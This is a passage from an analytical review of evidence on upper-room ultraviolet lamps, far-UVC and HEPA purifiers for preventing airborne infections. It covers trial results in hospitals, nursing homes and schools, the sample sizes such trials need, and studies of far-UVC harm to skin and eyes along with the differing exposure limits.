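The upper-room test finally took place in Lima, Peru. Escombe, Moore and colleagues (2009), in *Upper-Room Ultraviolet Light and Negative Air Ionization to Prevent Tuberculosis Transmission*, ran the lamps in four patient rooms on alternate days for 535 days. One group of guinea pigs breathed ward air only on days when the lamps were on, and another only on days when they were off. Both groups sampled air from the same patients, which avoids the main weakness of comparing two schools or two wards. The exhaust vents were low in the rooms, so the animals got the air that people breathe rather than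 air drawn straight from the lit zone.

Of the animals that breathed untreated air, 35% became infected, compared with 9.5% of those that breathed treated air. After adjusting for small differences in airflow, Escombe and colleagues estimated that the lamps prevented 70% of infections. This was fairly close to the 79% reduction in infectious particles predicted by their model of the lamps and the room's airflow. The rooms already had about 6 air changes per hour, so the lamps added the equivalent of roughly 14 more. The median humidity during the Lima trial was 77%, and ultraviolet light should work less well in such damp air.

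Mphaphlele and colleagues used the same alternating design in a South African hospital for patients with drug-resistant tuberculosis, with 90 guinea pigs in each group. Over seven months, the animals breathing untreated air became infected at 4.9 times the rate of those breathing treated air, which corresponds to about 80% protection (confidence interval roughly 64% to 88%). The raw count of infected animals gives 74%, but it counts an animal only once even if it inhaled two infectious particles. The researchers estimated that the lamps disinfected the air as well as about 24 air changes per hour would.

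The exhaust vents were near the ceiling during the first part of the study, when nine control animals and no treated ones became infected. The researchers worried that they were sampling air straight from the lit zone, so they moved the vents down to breathing height. Their estimates from after the move alone give about 76% protection, so the position of the vents made little difference.

The South African lamps produced an average of 19.5 microwatts per square centimeter in the upper part of the ward, and Downes gives 19 for the lit zone of a typical Pleasantville classroom, so weak lamps probably don't explain the failure in Pleasantville. However, the ward also had ceiling fans to carry air up into the light, and air may have mixed less well in the classrooms.

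### What the animals cannot show

Guinea pigs kept on a roof share only air with the patients, so any infection they catch from the patients must be airborne. The design therefore measures the lamps' effect on that air. It also avoids the loss of microbes that die in a mechanical sampler, because the animals' lungs do the sampling.

The animals could in theory have infected one another, but this seems unlikely to explain many of the infections. In one experiment in *Airflow constraints govern natural airborne transmission of tuberculosis*, healthy guinea pigs lived beside infected ones for 12 months, separated only by a perforated barrier, and did not catch the disease. In Lima, the infections were scattered randomly among the cages, apart from a cluster that appeared after someone cleaned an air ionizer and spread dust over nearby cages. Escombe and colleagues left those cages out of their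 main analysis.

Unlike the guinea pigs, a nurse leaning over a coughing patient also inhales the patient's breath before it can reach the lamps. If half of the nurse's exposure comes this way, removing 80% of the bacteria from shared air reduces total exposure by only 40%. Nurses can also catch tuberculosis elsewhere in the hospital or at home.

Tuberculosis is also an unusually favorable disease for this kind of test, because it spreads mainly through small airborne particles and patients release few infectious doses. Nardell gives an average of 1.25 a day for the whole Baltimore ward. At such low doses, infections fall almost in proportion to the concentration in the air. Ultraviolet light would probably be less effective against a disease that spreads partly by touch or whose patients release far more infectious particles. Researchers can use other animals to test whether this is true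 of COVID-19. Scientific American reported in 2022 that Nardell, who also worked on the South African study, had begun using that study's facility with hamsters and planned to compare far-UVC with upper-room light.

### Why the lamps fell out of use

Many schools and hospitals installed upper-room lamps after Wells's success, but failed trials in the following years discouraged people, as did worries about ozone, maintenance, and damage to skin and eyes. The prevailing belief that diseases spread mainly through large droplets also made treating the air seem of little use.

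Antibiotics could then cure tuberculosis, and vaccines promised to control measles and other common viral infections. A vaccinated child is protected on the bus and at home as well as in the classroom. According to Nardell, research on air disinfection all but ended. That was sensible for diseases with a good drug or vaccine, but it is weak evidence about how well the lamps could work against a new disease that has neither.

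Interest in ultraviolet lamps returned after 1985, when tuberculosis began rising again in the United States and drug-resistant strains spread through hospitals and prisons. Between 1997 and 2004, researchers tested upper-room lamps in 14 homeless shelters in six American cities. Some shelters had working lamps and others had placebo lamps that looked identical but gave off no ultraviolet light, and the two groups were due to switch halfway through. But tuberculosis was already declining by the time of the trial, and too few people in the shelters became infected to show whether the lamps worked.

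## Infection trials since 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic revived interest in testing air cleaning on people, and most of the larger trials since then have been in nursing homes. Residents rarely leave the building, so they have few chances to catch an infection elsewhere, and they get enough respiratory infections for researchers to count. Three randomized trials in nursing homes have reported results, one of ultraviolet lamps and two of HEPA purifiers. All three found fewer infections with the devices working, but none of the main results was statistically significant. If air cleaning had no effect, all three trials would still find fewer infections by chance about one time in eight.

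### Ultraviolet lamps in South Australia

Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025), in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, report on PETRA, a trial that ran in four nursing homes from August 2021 to November 2023. The researchers installed 179 germicidal ultraviolet units in corridors, lobbies, dining rooms and other shared spaces. They divided each home into two zones of about 44 beds. The units in one zone ran for six weeks while those in the other stayed off. After two weeks with all units off, the zones swapped, and the whole cycle took place seven times. The design is strong because it compares each zone with itself as well as with its neighbor, and both zones face the same visiting rules and local outbreaks.

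Residents had 248 respiratory infections with the units off and 227 with them on. The incidence rate ratio (IRR), the infection rate with the intervention divided by the rate without it, was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.09). The true effect could plausibly be anything from 23% fewer infections to 9% more.

The paper also reports a more favorable, statistically significant result of 12.2% fewer infections per week. Shoubridge and colleagues chose this analysis afterwards, because the trial had run much longer than planned. It fits a line to each group's running total of infections and compares the slopes. It deserves little weight because both analyses use the same 475 infections, and a running total carries every early outbreak into all the later weeks, which can make a chance difference look like a steady trend. The researchers applied a statistical correction for this, but their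 slopes still imply about 35 fewer infections over 110 weeks, when the actual difference was 21.

Shoubridge and Rogers (2026), in *How ultraviolet light could reduce respiratory infection in aged care*, nevertheless present the trial as showing a significant benefit. They estimate that the lamps could prevent 23,000 infections, 2,300 hospitalizations and 90 deaths a year across Australia. That estimate assumes about 92 fewer infections per 1,000 residents. The original paper derived that figure from the 9% reduction in its main analysis, but that reduction was not statistically significant.

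Staff knew when the units were on, which might have made them less likely to report a mild cough. Most of PETRA's other weaknesses would make a real benefit harder to detect. Bedrooms had no units, residents and staff moved freely between the zones, and a resident with the right symptoms counted as infected even after a negative test. Pandemic restrictions prevented the planned air sampling, so nobody knows how much virus the units removed. PETRA is decent evidence that units like these, used only in shared spaces, do not prevent much more than a quarter of residents' infections, but it is weak evidence about stronger or more widespread treatment.

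### Far-UVC in Danish nursing homes

The first infection results for far-UVC in nursing homes show a much larger effect. Kristensen and colleagues followed 635 residents of 12 Danish homes from November 2024 to April 2025 and counted infections that led to hospital treatment.

| Far-UVC lamps | Homes | Residents | Infections per 10,000 resident-days | Adjusted IRR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
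| None | 10 | 470 | 86.2 | 1 |
| Common rooms | 1 | 76 | 10.4 | 0.12 (0.04–0.34) |
| Common rooms and bedrooms | 1 | 89 | 59.1 | 0.69 (0.23–2.07) |

An 88% reduction would be extraordinary, and the lamps almost certainly don't explain all of it. The home with lamps in both its bedrooms and common rooms did much worse than the home with lamps only in its common rooms, although the light in their common rooms was about equally strong. If common-room lamps prevented 88% of infections, adding lamps in bedrooms should not bring most of those infections back.

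Each treatment group had only one home, so nobody can separate the effect of the lamps from everything else about that home. The researchers did not assign homes at random, but doing so would not have solved this problem. The home with the best result had younger residents, and its staff cleaned the common rooms every day, which only a tenth of the comparison homes did. Kristensen and colleagues adjusted for age but not for cleaning. A lucky winter, or a manager reluctant to send people to hospital, could also produce a low count.

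The types of infection are another reason for doubt. The total includes urinary and bloodstream infections, which often come from bacteria already living in the patient's body. In the home with the best result, the IRR was 0.18 for respiratory infections and 0.12 for all infections, so the other infections must have fallen even more. Far-UVC disinfects surfaces too, but it is hard to see why it would prevent urinary infections better than colds and flu. Differences between this home and the others in general care, or in how readily they used the hospital, would explain the pattern better.

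Kristensen and colleagues registered the trial in April 2026, a year after it ended, so readers cannot compare the analysis with a public plan made in advance. An ethics committee approved their protocol in June 2024, but they later added infections of unknown origin to the main analysis and dropped some other outcomes. At least one author is affiliated with UV Medico, which made the lamps.

The paper calls the results preliminary and says they justify a randomized trial, which seems right. It also mentions that the researchers found a few lamps unplugged.

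### Weak purifiers in English care homes

*High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes* (Hay, Brierley and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, AFRI-c, which took place in 91 English care homes between 2021 and 2024. About half of the homes received up to five purifiers for communal rooms and up to 16 for bedrooms. Each home took part for one winter. Residents with purifiers in both their bedrooms and communal rooms had 0.99 respiratory infections per winter, compared with 1.04 in the control homes. The adjusted incidence rate ratio was 0.92, with an interval of 0.64 to 1.33.

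The trial's interval includes everything from a third fewer infections to a third more, and Hay and colleagues acknowledge that a worthwhile reduction, such as 25%, remains possible. The data therefore don't support the statement in the University of Bristol's press release, *Portable air filters don't cut infection rates in care homes*, that the purifiers "made no difference". They also don't support the even firmer title of an article by Hunter and Brainard (2026), *Air filters don’t stop you catching infectious respiratory diseases, landmark study indicates*.

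The purifiers were also weak. The researchers had the bedroom machines run on their sleep setting to keep them quiet. That setting delivers 60 cubic meters of clean air an hour, which adds 1.5 eACH in a 40-cubic-meter bedroom. The machines in communal areas delivered 160 cubic meters an hour, often in much larger rooms. In CIDRAP News' *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?*, Joseph Allen of Harvard and Linsey Marr of Virginia Tech independently estimate that the machines provided one or two air changes per hour; CDC recommends at least five.

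If a room already gets 1.5 air changes per hour, adding another 1.5 halves the virus in its shared air. If half of residents' infections come from that air, the purifiers would prevent about a quarter of all infections, an effect AFRI-c could easily have missed. Hay and colleagues reply that care homes would not have accepted more machines, or the extra noise, cold drafts and cost of stronger ones. That is a fair defense of the trial as a test of what care homes will tolerate, but it doesn't make the trial a good test of whether cleaner air prevents infections.

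Allen and Marr also suspect that the purifiers were often off. They cite the paper's phrase "there was low intervention adherence", but they seem to have misread it. The phrase introduces one of six possible explanations for the result, and the next sentence gives an argument against it. For the median resident, staff recorded the bedroom purifier as in use on 97% of days. These were daily reports by busy staff rather than meter readings, so the purifiers could still have been off for part of the day.

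Rees, Kipping and colleagues (2026) interviewed staff, residents and relatives for *Implementation and acceptability of high efficiency particulate air filters*, and also concluded that poor adherence does not explain the result. But they found that keeping the machines on took some effort, and that staff may have under-reported mild infections. CIDRAP News reported that one resident kept turning off the nearest purifier to save electricity.

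### Stronger purifiers in Australian bedrooms

A smaller Australian trial used much stronger machines. Abdul Khadar, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Air Purifiers and Acute Respiratory Infections in Residential Aged Care*, put purifiers in the private bedrooms of 135 residents in three homes. The machines provided at least 8 air changes per hour normally and 3 in sleep mode. Each resident was due to have a working purifier for about three months and an identical machine without its filter for another three. Neither the residents nor the researcher who judged whether they were infected knew which machines had filters.

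With a working filter, 24.8% of residents caught a respiratory infection, compared with 34.2% without one (odds ratio 0.57, confidence interval 0.32 to 1.04). The best estimate is that the filters prevented about a quarter of infections, though the trial was too small to rule out no effect. The paper's conclusion that the purifiers "do not reduce" infections describes these results poorly.

Among the 104 residents who completed both halves, the reduction was just large enough to be statistically significant. That result is less reliable than the main one because it leaves out 31 residents, 27 of whom had died, and excluding people after randomization can make the two groups less alike.

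The trial may also overestimate the benefit. A purifier in a private bedroom can protect the occupant only from virus that visitors or staff bring in. Many of them come close to wash, dress or move the resident, and a purifier across the room does little to stop the resident from inhaling their breath at that distance. The communal rooms had no purifiers. Preventing a quarter of all infections under these conditions would be a surprisingly large effect, so chance may explain part of the result.

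### Schools and day-care centers

Tampere University's *Air purification reduces children's morbidity in the daycare* (2024) reports that illness fell by 18% in four Helsinki day-care centers when they used purifiers. The purifiers raised clean airflow to between two and three times its previous level. But the final analysis included only 51 of the 262 children invited, so the 18% figure is very uncertain.

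*Air Cleaners and Respiratory Infections in Schools* describes an even smaller Swiss study, in two secondary school classes over seven winter weeks. The researchers counted 13 absences for respiratory infections with air cleaners and 22 without. They estimated a relative risk of 0.73, with an interval of 0.44 to 1.18.

A larger Italian trial randomly assigned purifiers among 95 classrooms. According to *Ventilation and filtration strategies to reduce respiratory infections in schools*, a review that cites it, the purifiers cut air pollution by 28% and absences by 11%. Less pollution might reduce absences from causes such as asthma without preventing any infections.

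*Air Purifier Intervention for Respiratory Viral Exposure in Elementary Schools* reports on an American trial in which HEPA purifiers did not reduce overall exposure to respiratory viruses, though they did reduce the diversity of viruses by about a third. Respiratory viruses were present in 98.5% of air samples. The trial measured viruses in the air, so infections caught at home or on the bus can't explain the result. Perhaps the purifiers were too weak for rooms full of children, or the samplers were close to children who were shedding virus. High exposure was associated with more absences, so cleaner air would probably have had some benefit.

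Reviews of the evidence also differ in how they treat weak studies. Hay and colleagues cite two systematic reviews as concluding that portable HEPA filters do not reduce respiratory infections in homes and offices. Kristensen and colleagues describe one of these, led by Julii Brainard in 2023, as finding no clear evidence that air treatment reduces infections. This weaker claim is easier to defend because there were so few trials to review. The ultraviolet trials in Brainard's review took place in private homes, a hospital ward and an office building.

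The newer schools review covers 62 publications and concludes that filtration complements ventilation effectively. But it includes models and particle measurements, and the evidence that filtration reduces particles is much stronger than the evidence that it reduces infections. Its conclusion is compatible with Brainard's because the two reviews mostly address different questions.

### How large a trial has to be

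PETRA was designed to have an 89% chance of detecting a 50% reduction in infections. AFRI-c and the Australian bedroom trial were also designed to detect a 50% reduction. If air cleaning in part of a building prevents 10% to 20% of infections, trials of this size will often fail to detect the effect.

The precision of an IRR depends mainly on the number of infections. If infections were independent of one another, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm would be

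standard error = √(1/a + 1/b)

where a and b are the numbers of infections in the two groups. With PETRA's 248 and 227, this gives 0.092. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, a trial needs a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors. For PETRA that is 0.26 on the logarithmic scale, or a 23% reduction. If the lamps really prevented 10% of infections, PETRA had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting it.

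Even this is optimistic, because infections come in outbreaks, and one infected visitor can by chance add ten cases to one group. PETRA's published interval probably understates the true uncertainty. It is about as narrow as it would be if every infection were independent, which Shoubridge and colleagues acknowledge they had to assume.

AFRI-c counted 832 infections, nearly twice as many as PETRA, but its interval was about twice as wide. That interval implies a standard error of 0.187, compared with 0.069 if the infections had been independent. AFRI-c compared different homes, which vary in their outbreaks, their residents and how carefully staff record symptoms such as a runny nose. PETRA removed much of that variation by comparing the same zones with the lamps on and off.

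The table gives the trial size needed for an 80% chance of detecting various reductions in infections. The middle column assumes that infections are independent, and the last column scales up the AFRI-c trial based on the precision it achieved.

| True reduction | Infections needed, if independent | Homes needed, with AFRI-c's design |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 | 50 |
| 30% | 250 | 200 |
| 20% | 640 | 500 |
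| 10% | 2,800 | 2,200 |

At PETRA's infection rate, recording 2,800 infections would take about 1.3 million bed-days, or 3,500 residents for a year, which is six times the size of PETRA before allowing for outbreaks. With AFRI-c's design, detecting a 10% reduction would take about one in seven of England's 15,000 care homes. Switching devices on and off within the same homes is therefore much more practical than recruiting more homes, provided that residents and staff can't tell when the devices are working.

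### Trials with placebo lamps

In two ultraviolet trials, no one in the building was told which areas were being treated. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* (Nix, Meeker and colleagues, 2024) describes the design of a far-UVC trial in three nursing homes in Nova Scotia, Canada. The researchers randomized "neighborhoods" of 18 to 36 residents to have either far-UVC lamps or identical-looking lamps that emit only visible light. The lamps are in hallways, living rooms and dining rooms, where residents spend about three to four hours a day.

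PRiVII counts viral infections only after a positive nasal swab, which avoids some of PETRA's uncertainty about what made people ill. Frail residents often become confused or unsteady instead of coughing, so nurses check for those signs every day and test residents who show them.

But the trial is small, with 178 participants and 30 infections after about a year. Nix and colleagues calculated that detecting a 30% reduction would take 470 to 968 participants, even before allowing for similarities within neighborhoods. They added a third home and another year, and expected to reach about 500 participants. They also switched to stronger lamps partway through, after the American exposure limits rose, so the earlier data come from a weaker treatment. Bedrooms had no lamps, partly for safety and privacy, and partly because the researchers declined help from industry and could not afford the lamps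 without it.

Nix and colleagues planned to finish their trial in April 2025, and ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* lists it as completed. They do not appear to have published results by early December 2026.

The French trial, RESPROTECT, is larger. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* (Cornille, Luneau and colleagues, 2026) describes 848 devices in the communal areas of 12 nursing homes, or about 71 per home, compared with 45 in PETRA. All the devices appear to be on, but an internal filter blocks the ultraviolet light in half of the homes each winter. Each home had working devices in one winter and blocked ones in the other, in random order. The second winter's follow-up ended on April 30, 2026.

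RESPROTECT's main outcome is severe respiratory infection, in which the resident needs oxygen, or goes to hospital or dies within 30 days. These events are harder to overlook than a cough and matter more to residents, but they are much rarer. Cornille and colleagues expected 17 severe infections per 100 residents a year without ultraviolet light, while PETRA's rate for all respiratory infections was about 87. Like the earlier trials, RESPROTECT has the power to detect a 50% reduction, so if it finds no significant difference, a 10% or 20% reduction would still be quite possible.

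Blueprint Biosecurity, the nonprofit that funds the EXHALE studies of human breath, is planning a far-UVC trial in about 50 settings. If these were 50 nursing homes and the trial had AFRI-c's design, it could reliably detect an effect only if far-UVC cut infections by at least half. Alternating real and blocked light within each home over several winters would make a trial in the same 50 homes far more informative.

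Some proposed studies would produce little evidence about infections, however large they were. CHAIR's *Canadian Hospitals Prepare to Test the Final Step in Engineered Infection Prevention* (2026) announces hospital pilots of an upper-room ultraviolet device, which the group hopes will cut the spread of respiratory viruses by more than 30%. The pilots depend on funding, and they would compare infections with those under baseline conditions. Respiratory infections vary so much from winter to winter that a 30% fall could easily occur without the device.

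### Why infections fall less than airborne microbes

Ultraviolet lamps removed more than 90% of live bacteria in several chamber experiments, while the better infection trials are compatible with anything from no benefit to perhaps a third fewer infections. There are several possible explanations, and more than one could be true:

- The devices were too weak. AFRI-c's purifiers probably removed about half of the virus from shared air at best, and nobody measured what PETRA's lamps removed.
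- Residents caught infections in untreated places. PETRA left out bedrooms, and the Australian purifier trial left out communal rooms.
- Close contact caused many of the infections. Nursing home staff have to lean over residents to feed, wash and dress them.
- Pandemic precautions had already reduced airborne spread. Masks and limits on visitors were common early in PETRA and AFRI-c, although they had mostly ended by AFRI-c's third winter, which supplied 65% of its data.
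- Some of the recorded illnesses were not infections that cleaner air could prevent. About half of those in the Australian purifier trial had no identified pathogen.
- The trials were too small, so chance hid a real benefit.
- Shared air causes few infections in nursing homes. Hay and colleagues consider this possible, and if it is true, even excellent air cleaning would disappoint there.

Even a very effective lamp can have a small effect on infections once these losses combine. Suppose lamps remove 80% of the virus from the air in common rooms. If residents receive 40% of their total exposure in those rooms, and half of that comes from shared air rather than close contact, the lamps reduce total exposure by 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 16%. The chamber result of 80% and a trial result near 16% would then be consistent. The 40% and the half are guesses because nobody has good measurements of either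 for nursing homes.

The reduction in infections could be larger than 16%, because a resident who avoids infection also can't pass it on, as with measles in the Philadelphia schools. But staff and visitors keep bringing in new infections, which limits how many more infections the lamps can prevent by interrupting transmission inside the home.

Measuring both the air and infections in the same trial would help distinguish between these explanations. RESPROTECT does this by testing communal air for COVID-19, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus every seven weeks. But its tests detect viral RNA rather than live virus, so the lamps could be working well even if the amount of RNA in the air barely changes.

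## Studies of harm to skin and eyes from far-UVC

The American exposure limit, which let the Nova Scotia researchers use stronger lamps, allows the eyes seven times as much far-UVC as the international limit. The choice of limit affects infections as well as safety because it caps how much far-UVC a room can have. Most of the evidence on harm comes from cells, skin samples and rodents, and much more of it concerns skin than eyes. All doses below are in millijoules per square centimeter (mJ/cm²).

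### How far the light reaches

Ultraviolet light damages DNA mainly by bonding neighboring letters of the genetic code together. These bonds, called cyclobutane pyrimidine dimers (CPDs), can become mutations if a cell divides before repairing them. Skin cancer probably starts in the dividing cells at the base of the epidermis, the skin's outer layer, which is 50 to 150 micrometers thick. The top 8 to 20 micrometers are dead cells, according to the German Commission on Radiological Protection's *Risks of using far-UVC radiation for disinfection in the presence of people* (2023).

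Proteins in this dead layer strongly absorb short wavelengths. Light at 207 nanometers loses half its intensity in about 0.3 micrometers of tissue, compared with about 3 micrometers at 250 nanometers, according to *207-nm UV Light*. At those rates, 10 micrometers of dead skin would let through about a tenth of the light at 250 nanometers but less than a billionth at 207. Light at 222 nanometers penetrates to a depth between the two, and only traces reach the uppermost living cells.

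The cornea, the clear front of the eye, has no outer layer of dead cells. The German commission cites a measurement in which about 80% of far-UVC passed through tear fluid, which people often credit with protecting the cornea. Living cells on the cornea's surface therefore absorb most of the far-UVC. The eye sheds these cells within a day or two, and the stem cells that replace them sit at the cornea's edge under at least three layers of other cells.

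Far-UVC does not penetrate deeply into tissue, but it can damage the cells it reaches. In tiny transparent worms, 20 to 40 mJ/cm² at 222 nanometers seriously damaged nerve cells 1 to 2 micrometers below the surface. The same dose at 254 nanometers spared those cells but harmed egg cells 20 to 60 micrometers down.

### Why the lamps need filters

A lamp's filter blocks longer wavelengths, which go deeper into tissue. In a 2015 experiment with an unfiltered lamp, two of four volunteers developed CPDs and signs of redness. About 3% of that lamp's ultraviolet output was above 250 nanometers.

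*Exposure of Human Skin Models to KrCl Excimer Lamps*, a 2021 Columbia University study, compared lamps with and without a filter on laboratory-grown skin. The unfiltered lamp caused CPDs at doses as low as 23 mJ/cm². The filtered lamp caused no significant increase in CPDs at doses up to 150 mJ/cm², and a small increase at 500 mJ/cm². In *Improved Spectral Purity of 222-nm Irradiation Eliminates Detectable Cyclobutylpyrimidine Dimers Formation*, Ivanova, Svilenska and colleagues found that with better filtering, even high, repeated doses caused no detectable damage. Some of the harm that researchers have attributed to far-UVC may therefore have come from other wavelengths.

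Nobody has studied how well the filters last over years of use, and the German commission worries that online shops will sell lamps without them.

### Cells and human skin

Far-UVC does harm cells that have no dead layer above them. *222-Nanometer Far-UVC Exposure Results in DNA Damage and Transcriptional Changes* reports on single layers of human skin and retinal cells exposed to 222-nanometer light for up to an hour, a dose of about 260 mJ/cm². These cells survived without CPDs, while cells exposed to 254-nanometer light died. But the surviving cells grew more slowly, and more of them carried γH2AX, a chemical mark that forms where DNA strands break. *Far-ultraviolet light causes direct DNA damage in human lung cells and tissues* reports the same mark in lung cells and windpipe tissue at doses from 5 to 50 mJ/cm². Light from a ceiling lamp can't reach the lungs, so that result matters mainly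 for proposals to disinfect patients' airways.

Far-UVC damages intact skin much less. Buonanno, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *222 nm far-UVC light and skin health*, tested live skin left over from surgery on 17 women. A dose of 100 mJ/cm² generally caused no CPDs. A dose of 500 mJ/cm² caused some, and more in pale skin than in dark skin. A day after the higher dose, 1.6% of cells had a marker of broken DNA strands, compared with 11.4% after the same dose at 254 nanometers.

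Buonanno and colleagues also measured the dead layer in 25 adults. It averaged 11 micrometers and did not vary significantly with sex, skin color or age. However, all the samples came from the abdomen, and eyelids have much thinner skin.

Volunteer studies agree fairly well with the laboratory work. Japanese researchers exposed the backs of 20 people to 500 mJ/cm² and saw no redness, though biopsies showed a small, statistically significant rise in CPDs. *Extreme Exposure to Filtered Far‐UVC* (Eadie, Barnard and colleagues, 2021) describes one pale-skinned person who exposed their forearms to as much as 18,000 mJ/cm², about 800 times the international daily limit. The skin turned yellow for up to a day after a dose of 6,000 mJ/cm², but it never reddened. This result makes acute burns from a properly filtered lamp very unlikely, but a test on one person provides little evidence about cancer.

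*The impact of far-UVC radiation (200–230 nm) on pathogens*, a review of a century of data, reports that most studies found no damage at 150 mJ/cm², but at least five found cell damage at much lower doses. Bare cells and poor filtering could explain some of these results.

CPDs may also be the wrong measure of harm. In a 2023 experiment, hairless mice received 25 mJ/cm² a day for 40 days, just above the international limit. They had no sunburn or DNA damage, but their skin produced many more reactive oxygen species, unstable molecules that can damage proteins and DNA, and slightly more of an enzyme associated with skin aging. Nobody knows whether years of such exposure would be harmful.

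### Long-term mouse studies

The best evidence on cancer comes from a Columbia study of 96 hairless mice. For 66 weeks, three groups of 24 were exposed to far-UVC for eight hours a day, five days a week, at average daily doses of 55, 130 or 400 mJ/cm², while a fourth group had no exposure. The researchers found no sign of extra skin cancer or other skin damage at any dose.

Mice in the highest-dose group received a total of about 132,000 mJ/cm², roughly what an office worker would receive in 24 years at the international limit, or in about three and a half years at the American eye limit.

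The groups were small, though. If none of 24 mice develops a tumor, the true risk could still be as high as 12%. Mice also differ from people in skin and lifespan, so comparing their total dose to 24 years of office work is only a rough guide to human risk.

*Long-term Effects of 222-nm ultraviolet radiation C Sterilizing Lamps on Mice* (2020) describes a test that was tougher in one respect: some of the mice lacked a gene for repairing ultraviolet damage. These mice received 50 or 100 mJ/cm² twice a week for 10 weeks, and ordinary hairless mice received 500 mJ/cm² three times a week. Neither group developed skin tumors or corneal damage during 15 weeks of observation. But even at the higher dose, the repair-deficient mice received only as much light in total as a worker would in about 88 days at the international exposure limit.

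One group estimated that chronic exposure at 222 nanometers carries about a ten-millionth of the skin cancer risk of exposure at 254 or 300 nanometers. The risk is surely lower at 222, but that figure deserves little trust, because the researchers had measured skin's transmission of light only at wavelengths above 235 nanometers and had to extrapolate to shorter ones.

Arden, Talayero Schettino and colleagues (2025), in *Chronic Far-UVC (222nm) Light Exposure of SKH-1 Hairless Mice*, examined the eyes of the same Columbia mice. They tested eyesight by watching whether the mice turned their heads to follow moving stripes. They found no relationship between dose and sharpness of vision, eye pressure or the growth of blood vessels into the cornea.

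The eye result is weaker evidence than the skin result. Of the 83 eyes photographed well enough to assess, 72 had blood vessels in the cornea, and the unexposed mice had them too. The strain seems to develop this eye disease even without exposure, which could easily hide a modest effect of the light. By the end, only 73 of the 96 mice were available for the eyesight test.

### Rat and human eyes

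Kaidzu and colleagues in Japan exposed rats to several wavelengths and looked for corneal injury 24 hours later:

| Wavelength (nm) | Approximate threshold for injury (mJ/cm²) | Where CPDs appeared in the cornea |
|---|---|---|
| 207 | 15,000 | Surface layer |
| 222 | 5,000 | Surface layer |
| 235 | 300 | Middle of the outer tissue |
| 254 | 20 | All layers |

By this measure, 222-nanometer light is 250 times less harmful to the eye than 254-nanometer light. Two things weaken the result. The German commission points out that the researchers used a light meter the manufacturer normally calibrates for 172 nanometers, so the doses could be wrong. The same researchers also later found that a dose of 2,500 left CPDs throughout the edge of the cornea, where the stem cells are. At 5,000, the damage was strong and clearly included the deepest cells.

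Experiments on people in the 1970s gave a far lower threshold. Donald Pitts found that 10 mJ/cm² of light between 215 and 225 nanometers was enough to cause photokeratitis, a painful inflammation of the cornea. That dose is below even the international limit. But Pitts's equipment probably let through some longer wavelengths, which would have done much of the damage.

Newer volunteer studies support that explanation. In *Interventional human ocular safety experiments for 222‐nm far‐ultraviolet‐C lamp irradiation*, five people received between 22.5 and 75 mJ/cm² over two to six hours, and none developed photokeratitis. If 10 mJ/cm² were enough to cause it, at least some of them should have had sore eyes. *222 nm Far-UVC from filtered Krypton-Chloride excimer lamps* describes students who worked under ceiling lamps for five hours a day on three consecutive days. They reported no significant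 eye discomfort, although most received less than 20 mJ/cm² a day. The researchers measured these doses at the top of the head, and the eyes probably received less.

There has been very little follow-up of people exposed to far-UVC at work. Six doctors, five of whom wore glasses, used an examination room with far-UVC lamps for about an hour a day over a year. They had no eye damage, but their daily dose was at most 2.8 mJ/cm², an eighth of the international limit. *Ocular safety of 222-nm far-ultraviolet-c full-room germicidal irradiation* (2024) extended the follow-up to 36 months with four participants. If an injury affected one worker in ten, a group of four would have no cases about two times out of three.

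None of these newer studies gave people even half of the daily dose that the American eye limit allows.

### Where the two limits come from

The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP) uses one curve for both eyes and skin. The curve gives each wavelength a weight according to how harmful it is, with a maximum of 1 at 270 nanometers. There the limit is 3 mJ/cm² in eight hours. For other wavelengths,

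limit = 3 ÷ weight

The weight at 222 nanometers is 0.132, which gives 22.7 mJ/cm², usually rounded to 23. At 254 nanometers it is 0.5, which gives 6.

The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) kept the same UV exposure limits for decades. In 2021 two specialists, David Sliney and Bruce Stuck, argued that Pitts's impure light source had made short wavelengths look more dangerous than they are. They drew on the newer rat, mouse and volunteer studies to propose separate limit curves for eyes and skin. ACGIH adopted these at the end of 2021 and published them in its 2022 guidelines.

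| Wavelength (nm) | International limit (mJ/cm²) | US limit, eyes | US limit, skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 | 49.5 | 1,626 | 3,802 |
| 222 | 22.7 | 160.7 | 479 |
| 230 | 16 | 46.8 | 158.5 |
| 254 | 6 | 6 | 10 |

The American skin limit applies only when the eyes are not exposed, so the eye limit applies in an ordinary room. At 222 nanometers, the eye limit is about a thirtieth of the dose that injured rats' corneas. At 254 nanometers, where both bodies allow 6 millijoules per square centimeter, the limit is about a third of the dose that caused injury.

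The higher American limit makes good filters more important. Safety assessors divide the exposure at each wavelength by the limit for that wavelength, then add the results. If 3% of a lamp's output were at 270 nanometers, the lamp's American eye limit would fall from 161 mJ/cm² to about 62, while its international limit would fall only from 23 to 19.

The German commission agrees that the old limit looks conservative but does not think the new studies justify raising it. Some of the studies had doubtful light measurements, and others tested the researchers themselves or very few volunteers. ACGIH says its limits are guidelines for workers, not legal standards, but some manufacturers already advertise products as complying with them.

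### How the limit caps the cleaning rate

Spread evenly over eight hours, the international limit allows about 0.8 microwatts per square centimeter (22.7 mJ/cm² ÷ 28,800 seconds), and the American eye limit about 5.6. If the whole room had that much light, the eACH formula would give the following:

| Limit | Average light (µW/cm²) | eACH, COVID-19 virus (k = 1.06) | eACH, coronavirus OC43 (k = 12.4) |
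|---|---|---|---|
| International | 0.8 | 3 | 36 |
| US, eyes | 5.6 | 21 | 250 |

In a room with 1.5 air changes per hour, raising the dose from 23 mJ/cm² to the American limit would lower the share of COVID-19 virus left in the air from 33% to 7%, and of OC43 from 4% to 0.6%. The dispute over limits therefore matters most if the low estimates of k are right, since under the high estimates lamps can clear most of the virus at 23 mJ/cm².

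Real rooms may not reach even these figures, because installers have to keep the brightest place where someone might sit within the limit, which leaves the rest of the room dimmer. In the Leeds chamber, lamps close to the international limit averaged only about 0.35 microwatts.

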